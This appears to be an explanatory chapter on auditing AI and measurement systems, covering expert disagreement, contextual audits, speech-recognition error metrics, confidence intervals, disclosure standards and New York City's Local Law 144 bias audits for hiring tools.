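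The psychiatrists disagreed systematically, and their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another emphasised keeping the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings erases real professional differences. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 5 and another rates it 1, the average of 3 suggests that the reply is mediocre, although neither psychiatrist thinks so.

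Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, and they rated replies to invented messages with no patient history. Their five-point scale may also explain part of the contrast with HealthBench, where physicians answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, because a scale probably leaves more room for personal philosophy.

### Keeping the disagreement

Auditors commonly settle disagreements about the correct label by majority vote. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects that this hides the disagreement. Its example is bone marrow cells, which trained pathologists often classify differently. A system with 94% accuracy on majority-vote labels matches the label for 94% of the cells, but is not necessarily right about 94% of them. One alternative is a soft label, which records how opinion is divided. If two of three pathologists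 consider a cell abnormal, its label is 67% abnormal.

The choice of annotators and the method of combining their labels can affect which system wins. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a 2018 study of biomedical image analysis competitions in which both factors changed the rankings.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI advice on cancer treatment, keeps experts' disagreements as data rather than pressing them to agree. Two oncologists labelled 50 cases and explained each judgement, without seeing the AI systems' answers, the benchmark's labels or each other's judgements. Where they disagreed, their explanations let a reader see whether they interpreted the evidence differently or had different standards. Their rate of agreement would be a poor estimate for ordinary cases, because 30 of the 50 came from cases on which the AI systems had disagreed.

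### Contextual audits and symmetry

Harvey and colleagues propose a method for systems that measure something about people when no measurement can serve as undisputed ground truth. Their contextual audit begins with one specific use of a system. The auditors observe and interview the people who use it, and read its documentation and the research behind it. Before any quantitative test, they answer five questions:

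- What does the system record, and what does it infer from the recording?
- How do people make the thing being measured visible to the system?
- How do people in this field establish ground truth, and how did they do so in the past?
- What assumptions does that ground truth contain?
- How could those assumptions cause harm in this use?

The answers guide which inputs the auditors choose, which groups they compare and what standard they apply to the outputs. If experts dispute the standard, the auditors apply symmetry, a principle from the sociology of science that calls for analysing rival theories in the same way, whether or not one believes them. They provisionally treat each measurement in turn as true and ask what would then be wrong with the other.

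An auditor could do the same with the psychiatrists' ratings, scoring each chatbot separately against each psychiatrist's standard. If one chatbot scored best on all three standards, a clinic could choose it without settling the dispute.

### The motion-capture case

Harvey and colleagues tried their method on motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body and software infers the position and size of the skeleton. It is used in films and games, workplace safety monitoring and physical therapy. The measurements have no agreed ground truth. For example, the length of a forearm could mean the length of either of its two bones, which nobody can measure directly in a living person, or a distance between points on the skin. Early researchers dismembered corpses or put pins into the bones of living people. Much of the data behind modern systems comes from a small number of thin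 male cadavers, so there is reason to suspect that these systems work less well for women and larger people.

In June and July 2023, the researchers trained for a day with motion-capture practitioners at New York University who worked on creative projects. They learned how the practitioners calibrated the cameras and placed the markers. After this setup, the practitioners trusted the measurements unless the figure on the screen looked distorted, for instance with an elongated neck, and did not check the measurements with another instrument.

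The researchers therefore measured 24 adults with both the 24-camera system and a tape measure. Twelve of the participants returned about a month later. For each body part, the researchers tested whether the difference between two measurements depended on the size of the body part:

difference = a + b × (average of the two measurements)

A constant difference of 2 cm between the two methods would matter little, because users could correct for it. If b is not zero, the methods diverge more for some people than for others. The researchers then added terms for session, body mass index (BMI), weight and sex, and called a relationship reliable if none of these factors had a statistically significant effect on the difference.

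| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Motion capture in the first and second sessions | Mostly reliable, but differences grew with size for wingspan and shoulder width |
| Motion capture and tape, by body size | Mostly reliable, but differences grew for narrower shoulders and greater height |
| Motion capture and tape, by sex | No significant differences |
| Motion capture and tape, by session | No significant differences |

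Treating the tape and the motion capture symmetrically leaves two explanations for the shoulder result. The tape measurements may be sensitive to posture, or the motion capture software may misjudge narrow shoulders. The data cannot show which is true, but they give later auditors a reason to include people with narrow shoulders. The two methods also measured slightly different distances, since the researchers ran the tape across the back while the software measured a straight line between two points.

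Harvey and colleagues call all of these findings exploratory, and the reassuring ones need as much caution as the others. With 24 people, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of reliability. One male researcher took most of the men's tape measurements and one female researcher took most of the women's, so differences in their technique could have hidden a difference between the sexes. The height result appeared only when the model included both BMI and weight, which are hard to separate from height because BMI is calculated from weight and height.

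### How well does the method work?

Another team could repeat the measurements, since the researchers published their protocol and code, but it might not choose to measure the same things. That choice depended on what the researchers noticed in the studio and considered important, and no second team independently observed the same practitioners. The researchers were also not experts in motion capture and expected to place markers less accurately than the practitioners would, so the results partly reflect the researchers' own skill.

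The method took a day of training, two weeks of experiments, interviews and a literature review, and produced only exploratory findings about one motion-capture stage. That much work would be easier to justify for a system that monitors workers' safety than for one that animates game characters. Symmetry takes less work because an auditor can apply it to any two existing sets of measurements, but it cannot reveal an error that both sets share. Measurements from the motion-capture system and the tape measure both depend on the assumption that people have standard body landmarks, so they could agree and still both be wrong for a person whose body differs.

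Contextual audits are hard to compare because each follows local practice. If auditors at another studio chose other body parts and groups, nobody could use the two audits to rank the systems. A shared procedure would help, and *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes one for auditing speech recognition in particular language communities. Auditors first define the setting, the users and the level of risk, and then build a test set from local speech, including idioms and switches between languages. They appoint evaluators who are fluent in each variety of the language, classify the failures, and finally settle the classifications and decide on repairs.

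The procedure allows small pilot audits but requires them to report how many speakers, utterances and minutes of audio they used, along with the devices and recording conditions. Readers could then see whether two audits differed because of the software or because one used noisier recordings. The error rates would still not be directly comparable, since each community would have its own test set.

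### When only the measure is in dispute

In speech recognition, auditors can usually establish what a person said. The standard metric is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference transcript

Before calculating the error rate, auditors "clean" both the reference and the software's transcript, for example by removing punctuation and filler words. What they remove can change which service has the lower error rate. Suppose a person says "I I want um tea". Service A writes "I want tea" and service B writes "I I want um tree". If the auditor keeps every word, A has two deletions in five words, an error rate of 40%, and B has one substitution, a rate of 20%. If the auditor removes repetitions and fillers from all the transcripts, A has no errors and B has one in three words, or 33%.

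In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in practice. They tested six commercial services on recordings of 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it. They compared five levels of cleaning, all of which they consider defensible. On the speech of people with aphasia, OpenAI's Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but significantly worse with extensive cleaning.

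The main result was that all six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Cleaning changed a service's average error rate by no more than about 2 points, which is enough to swap the ranking of two similar services but not to remove that gap. The services produced the transcripts in October 2023, so the ranking is out of date.

The purpose of a transcript can help auditors decide how to clean it. All six people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked preferred the most extensively cleaned version because it best reflected what they had meant to say. A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery, however, might need every repetition. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers gave the auditors a reason for their choice.

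The word error rate would be insufficient even if auditors agreed on how to clean the transcripts. Transcribing "the metrics" as "metrics" or as "the mets" gives an error rate of 50% in both cases, although only the first keeps the meaning. The metric also does not distinguish a mishearing from a hallucination, in which the software inserts a phrase that nobody said. Averages over all speakers hide differences too. Whisper ranked third among the six services for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia in the study and last for those with the most severe.

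Even the reference transcripts used to score speech recognition can be wrong. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (2021) describes a hypothetical audit that compares speech recognition for rural and urban speakers. The transcribers who produce the reference transcripts are urban, and they correct rural speakers' grammar despite instructions not to. The software transcribes what the speakers said, and the audit counts this as errors. The apparent difference disappears once the researchers correct the reference transcripts.

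### Audits built on an explicit claim

Auditors can handle competing measures by writing down exactly what the audit will test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. A complete claim names the system, the behaviour, the conditions, the metric and the acceptance criterion. For example, "this image classifier is robust" is too vague to audit, but an auditor can test whether a particular version keeps at least 90% accuracy on images with a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test would not show that the classifier is also robust to fog.

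Auditors can still choose different metrics under this approach, but readers can see when they have. Two results are comparable if their claims match, and if the claims don't match, readers can find the part that differs.

Owotogbe and colleagues wanted to know what else a robustness audit should include. They searched for studies published between January 2019 and February 2026. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 2,890 records and agreed on 96.23% (κ = 0.882). They then read 606 full texts and agreed on 94.22% (κ = 0.741). Kappa fell much more than raw agreement, partly because they rejected a larger share of studies at this stage, making chance agreement more likely. After a quality check, 74 studies remained.

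From these, the researchers derived 43 requirements. Auditors should, for example, justify what they exclude, state how limited access weakens the conclusion, and reassess the system after important changes. In a survey, 128 practitioners rated all 43, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Agreement with individual requirements ranged from 72% to 88%. Practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from outside suppliers and was added too late to be rated.

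The requirement to use standardised metrics where available had 83% agreement, but its 11% disagreement was the highest of the 43 requirements. In the comments, practitioners supported common metrics and terms but warned against forcing the same tools and methods on every system. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards should specify what a claim and its evidence must contain, but leave tests and thresholds adaptable.

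The survey is weak evidence that these are the right requirements. Only 8.31% of the 1,720 people invited responded. In the final sample, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and about a third had taken part in such an audit or assessment. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check its data or document its limits. The literature search covered only papers containing words such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed purely technical work.

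Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the evidence they request, the tests they choose and the conclusions they reach. A control group without the requirements would show whether the requirements make audits more consistent.

### A complete claim for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads nurses' notes on arriving patients and places each patient in an urgent or a non-urgent queue. Clinicians sometimes disagree about who is urgent, so the claim has to specify whose judgement counts. It could read:

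"Version 3.2 of the assistant, as installed in this hospital's emergency department, correctly separates urgent from non-urgent adult patients when nurses enter notes in English, at any time of day and with at most one vital sign missing. Three senior clinicians independently judge each of 2,000 consecutive eligible arrivals without seeing the assistant's answer. Of the patients all three consider urgent, the assistant places at most 2% in the non-urgent queue. Of those all three consider non-urgent, it places at most 15% in the urgent queue."

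The second limit is necessary because an assistant that called every patient urgent would never miss an urgent one. The hospital might choose 2% because its nurses, working without the assistant, miss 3% of urgent patients. The claim does not cover children or later versions of the assistant. It also does not cover what nurses do with the assistant's advice, which would need a test in actual use.

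Suppose the audit produces these results:

| Panel's judgement | Patients | Placed in the urgent queue | Placed in the non-urgent queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three say urgent | 300 | 295 | 5 |
| Clinicians disagree | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All three say non-urgent | 1,500 | 180 | 1,320 |

The assistant misses 5 of 300 urgent patients (1.7%) and raises 180 false alarms among 1,500 non-urgent ones (12%), so the results meet both criteria. But neither rate includes the 200 disputed patients. If the hospital wanted to protect everyone whom at least one clinician considers urgent, the assistant would have missed 45 of 500 patients (9%) and failed. The auditor should report the disputed cases separately, so that the hospital can decide whether it accepts the narrower definition of "urgent".

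## How certain is an audit result, and what must the report disclose?

The triage assistant missed 5 of 300 urgent patients, or 1.7%, and so met the hospital's limit of 2%. But with a different 300 urgent patients, it might have missed two or ten. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If auditors repeated the same study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval is roughly 0.5% to 3.8%, so the assistant may be well within the limit or worse than the nurses, who miss 3%.

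### The interval around an impact ratio

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.8, exactly on the four-fifths threshold. For small samples, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) recommends calculating the interval on the natural logarithm of the ratio. This helps because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so chance errors in it are lopsided. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample, is:

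SE = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

−0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.158 = −0.533 to 0.087

Converting back from logarithms (e^−0.533 and e^0.087) gives an interval of about 0.59 to 1.09 for the impact ratio. With ten times as many people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the interval narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88.

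The smaller sample is compatible with a severe disadvantage for women and also with a slight advantage. The larger one is good evidence of some disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. An auditor can decide in advance to treat the claim as supported if the whole interval is above 0.8, refuted if the whole interval is below it, and undecided otherwise. If the tool had selected 450 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.99 and the claim would be supported.

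Small audits often miss real gaps. If the true selection rates were 50% and 40%, an audit of 100 men and 100 women would find a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, only about 30% of the time. In a large audit, even a modest gap can be statistically significant. A US appeals court upheld an initial finding of discrimination in a promotion exam for Memphis police sergeants, based on a significance test, although the impact ratio was above 0.8.

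Auditors should calculate an interval for the comparison between two groups, because comparing the groups' separate intervals can mislead. The housing paper gives an example with rates of 60% among 200 people and 48% among 257. The two intervals overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

None of these intervals covers errors other than chance, and a larger sample does not correct a biased skills test.

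### When a test finds no failures

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 independent requests for dangerous instructions and it refuses all of them. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% for 300 trials gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The upper limit is approximately 3/n. At a failure rate of 1%, a chatbot that received a million such requests would comply with 10,000 of them. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

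The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when there are no failures, which wrongly suggests complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but understate the uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred.

Observed failures raise the required sample size further. If the triage assistant missed five urgent patients, the hospital would need a sample of about 520 urgent patients, not 300, to be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 2% of them.

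### Repeated runs and related questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation, including hardware and the environment in which an AI agent works. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating this uncertainty, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

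Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions from the randomness of the answers. If a model answers each of n questions K times:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance of answers / K) / n

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so going further requires more questions. An auditor who treats 100 questions with ten answers each as 1,000 independent results will report a confidence interval that is too narrow. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

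Questions can also depend on each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this dependence, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the "design effect", which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

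design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 300 dangerous requests were 30 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect would be 5.5, so the 300 requests would provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. A test with no failures would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, rather than 1%.

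Dependence can help when an auditor compares two systems. If both answer the same questions, the auditor can average the differences between their scores on each question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both systems, so some of the variation cancels out. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

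### Trying many metrics and reporting one

These calculations assume that the auditor didn't choose the metric because of its result. If an auditor tries 20 independent metrics on a tool that treats groups identically, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A vendor would have an incentive to publish whichever of the 20 made the tool look fairest.

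*One Model Many Scores* (2023) calls this "fairness hacking". Using models that predict public health care coverage, it shows that choices made during evaluation can give the same model very different fairness scores. It proposes a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers calculate the score for many combinations of plausible choices and report how much it varies.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated the problem with 2,430 versions of one experiment. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. The versions differed in the model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented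 their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

Statistical corrections can compensate for multiple tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The housing paper made three comparisons, and one had a p-value of 0.026, which would be significant on its own but not against the corrected threshold of 0.017. Readers can apply the correction only if the auditor discloses the number of tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a related practice, in which researchers look for subgroup differences after seeing the data and then present these analyses as planned.

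### Pre-registration

Researchers who pre-register a study publish a time-stamped plan before they collect data. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents in which researchers must state the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. They must also state how they will handle refusals and malformed answers, and how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. For the applicant-ranking tool, an auditor would specify in advance the vacancies, the period, the cut-off, the treatment of applicants whose sex is unknown, and whether the impact ratio or the false negative rate determines the audit result.

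The evidence that pre-registration works comes from research on people. Vaccaro cites studies in which pre-registered research reported smaller effects and more null results than other research. The difference could arise because registration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who register may also study different questions.

Horton and colleagues doubt that registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because researchers can afford to try versions until one works. Her argument is convincing for selective reporting, though cheap experiments are also easier for others to repeat. Publishing the code does not solve the problem, because it shows only the version the researchers kept.

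A more serious objection is that someone could run many tests first and register only the successful one. Vaccaro's template relies on researchers to disclose their pilot tests honestly. Auditors who depend on a company for data have a better safeguard, because a dated record of the data handover can show that the plan came first. If a public plan would let the vendor prepare for the test, the auditor can file the plan confidentially and publish it afterwards.

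Auditors can still follow up unexpected results after registration. If the ranking tool turned out to reject most applicants with career breaks, the auditor could report this as an exploratory finding and test it on new applications.

### What evaluation reports omit

Even a well-planned test is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know who ran it and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* proposes a standard summary of this context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. On the card, auditors report six kinds of context, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations.

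The researchers read 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this each one contained. They scored each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Context | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the auditor tested and why, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
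| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Only three reports gave any details about the selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison, not the auditors. Seven specified the auditors' access or resources. None described what changes would make its results obsolete. The reports scored higher on limitations, with an average of 1.30, but averaged only 0.56 on assumptions.

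The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review. The sample also includes developers' own papers and model descriptions, such as those for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't audits in the strict sense. A developer that tests its own model has no outside auditor to select, which probably explains part of the low score for integrity, but it should still disclose that it tested its own product.

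### Nine disclosures for fairness audits

Many organisations lack complete records of race or sex. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) studied how these gaps affect audits that compare ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. The audited models used US census survey data to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved house. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing differences between groups.

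When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. This doesn't by itself show an effect of missing labels, because the recommendation changed in 53.8% of cases when he kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed. The reruns also used different samples of people, so this baseline includes variation from sampling as well as from the algorithms' randomness. With a fixed sample, the baseline would be lower, and missing labels might then have a visible effect.

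With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, more than in the reruns. This figure was also misleading, because two of the methods then produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Often only the name of the recommended method had changed. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Another result concerned a method that equalises error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it worsened a measure that combined the two, such as accuracy for the worst-served combination. The method had mostly made the model worse for everyone, which is known as levelling down, rather than harming one subgroup in particular. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served subgroup. Only 1.7% of the cases where a gap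 narrowed met the audit's own accuracy requirement. Among those, a combined measure worsened in 61.7%, not clearly above the 55.0% from rerunning the ordinary model.

Tomar concludes that such an audit should disclose nine things:

1. Every method it compared.
2. The rule for choosing between them, including accuracy requirements and tie-breaks.
3. Which methods gave identical predictions.
4. How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels.
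5. How many demographic labels were available and how many were unknown.
6. Whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups.
7. Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, alongside the gaps by race and by sex.
8. Accuracy for the worst-served group, alongside overall accuracy.
9. Which group is worst served, and how often this changes between reruns.

The first three disclosures matter mainly when an audit chooses between methods, so an auditor of a single finished tool could usually leave them out. The other six are widely useful and require only one rerun and some extra calculations, with no new demographic data. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and kept them for measuring the gaps, so the experiments don't show how inaccurate the gaps become when the auditor lacks the labels too, as happens in New York's hiring audits. Nobody has yet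 tested whether the nine disclosures help regulators or other readers.

### Evaluation cards

Audit cards describe one audit at a time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines results from many sources and flags what is missing. They first extracted 730 recommendations on evaluation practice from 52 studies, then used them to derive a framework that follows an evaluation from design through preparation, execution and maintenance to publication. The system shows whether someone could repeat a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result, and whether different reports agree, but it does not grade evaluations.

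A single published score can be less certain than it looks. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the maximum answer length or the randomness setting. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

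The figures partly reflect what the databases behind the system contain. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation, but Reuel and colleagues had a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. No benchmark had a link to a pre-registered plan, but a plan published elsewhere might not have reached the database. The disagreement between organisations is harder to explain by missing records, because it comes from scores they did publish.

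### Publishing results for each item

A reader can calculate the confidence interval for an impact ratio from the size of each group and the number of people selected from it. Other checks require the result for every test item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the items, test conditions, responses and scores. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

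They used the archive to look for faulty questions. Models that do well on the rest of the test should also do better on a good question. One question in the knowledge benchmark MMLU had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test. Others had correlations near zero or below, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

The archive also revealed a problem in a bAbI task meant to test deduction, which asks which animals are afraid of which. Grouped by models' results, the questions fell into three clusters that closely matched the correct answers. For example, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in the same cluster. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, and an average score would hide this.

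If an auditor publishes item-level results, readers can account for related questions, compare two systems question by question, and recalculate the result with another metric. This makes selective reporting easier to detect, though readers still can't see tests that the auditor never published.

### Leaks, privacy and trade secrets

Developers may train on published test questions, which would ruin the test for later audits. According to the item-level paper, developers can filter out questions they know about, and evaluators can keep some questions secret, restrict access or delay publication. Filtering depends on the developer's goodwill, so the other safeguards are better for a test that an auditor wants to reuse. An auditor can also publish the scores with an anonymous number for each question and a label that groups related questions. Readers could then check the statistics but not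 the quality of the questions.

Privacy is a greater obstacle when the items are people. Applications contain names, work histories and sometimes health information, and removing the names may not be enough to hide who the applicants are. Even a summary table can reveal someone's result if they are the only person in a group. The auditor can publish counts for larger groups and let a second auditor inspect the individual records under a duty of confidentiality.

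Companies may have good reasons to keep model weights, training data or security weaknesses secret. *Audit Cards* suggests redacting them, which is already common practice in other fields. Redaction works best if the auditor marks each omission and gives the reason, so that readers know which part of the conclusion they can't check. Trade secrecy is a poor reason for withholding who paid for the audit, how long it took or what kind of access the auditor had, and these are among the details that reports most often omit.

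More disclosure leaves less time for testing, especially in small organisations. A short standard entry for each main result, with details in an annex, would reduce the time needed. Readers may also be unable to verify what an auditor discloses.

### A model entry

In the first example of the ranking tool, an impact ratio of 0.78 narrowly failed the four-fifths rule. An audit report could present the same result like this:

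| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool does not substantially disadvantage women when it shortlists applicants for this employer. |
| System | Version 4.1, sales vacancies, top 16% of applicants shortlisted. |
| Plan | Lodged on 2 September; data received on 9 September. Main metric: impact ratio. The claim is supported if the whole 95% interval is above 0.8, refuted if it is all below, and otherwise undecided. |
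| Data | All applications from January to June, one per person: 500 women, 500 men and 30 people of unknown sex, 5 of them shortlisted. The ratio leaves out the last group. |
| Result | Shortlisted: 70 women (14%) and 90 men (18%). Impact ratio 0.78, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.04. |
| Rerun | Six decisions changed; impact ratio 0.80. |
| Other tests | False negative rates by sex; impact ratios by race, and by race and sex combined. All results are in the annex. |
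| Auditor | Outside firm, chosen and paid by the employer; no other business with the employer or vendor. |
| Access | Applications and decisions, but not the model or its training data; 15 working days. |
| Withheld | Individual applications, for privacy. A second auditor may inspect them in confidence. |
| Valid until | The vendor changes the model or the employer changes the cut-off, and for 12 months at most. |
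| Conclusion | Undecided. The data are compatible with a serious disadvantage for women and with none. |

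## What happened when New York City fixed one metric by law?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios for some of the automated tools they use in hiring and promotion. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet put into force a law requiring independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's rules specify the formula for these ratios, so the resulting audits show how far a fixed formula makes audits comparable.

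### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment.

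The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or promotion. Under the final rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives an applicant-ranking tool a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each therefore needs an audit, but one who weights all three equally does not, even if it uses the same tool on the same applicants.

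The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the department does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14). The rules set no minimum ratio. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no specific action whatever the result, although laws against discrimination still apply. The penalty for breaking the audit law is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

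Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

### From average scores to the median

Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer set the cutoff. The department's first draft, in September 2022, told auditors to divide each group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group. This ratio depends on where the scale starts. If women average 570 and men 600 on a scale that starts at 400, the ratio is 0.95. If the vendor then subtracts 400 from every score, the ratio falls to 0.85 (170 / 200), although no applicant's relative position has changed.

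The second draft, in December 2022, replaced averages with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The final rules kept it. A scoring rate depends only on the order of the applicants, so it avoids the problem with the scale. But it looks at a single point in that order, and Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that it can miss large differences elsewhere. Here is a small example of their argument, with 100 women and 100 men:

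| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |

The median of the whole sample is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the published impact ratio would be 1. The first draft's formula would also give 1, because both groups average 50. The published ratio would not show how the groups' selection rates differ at other cutoffs. If the employer interviews only applicants with a score of 80, it selects 10% of the women and 30% of the men, and the women's ratio is 0.33. If it rejects only those with a score of 20, it selects 90% of the women and 70% of the men, and the men have the lower ratio, 0.78.

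Filippi and colleagues also tested the median rule on scores for 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model for differences by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 checks in all. In 16 checks, the median and the company's cut-off gave the same results under the four-fifths rule, so the median was often a fair substitute for this company's cut-off. In the other four, the results differed for at least one group, and in three of those the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 where the median did not. However, a cut-off in the middle of the scale is an easy test for the median rule because it is often close to the median.

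Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives, the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would detect the difference in the table, but they also count cut-offs that no employer would choose. If the auditor knows the employer's cut-off, calculating the ratio at that cut-off is simpler. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits under the law, so they had a commercial interest in the choice of metric. However, anyone can check their examples.

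### Why researchers found so few audits

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

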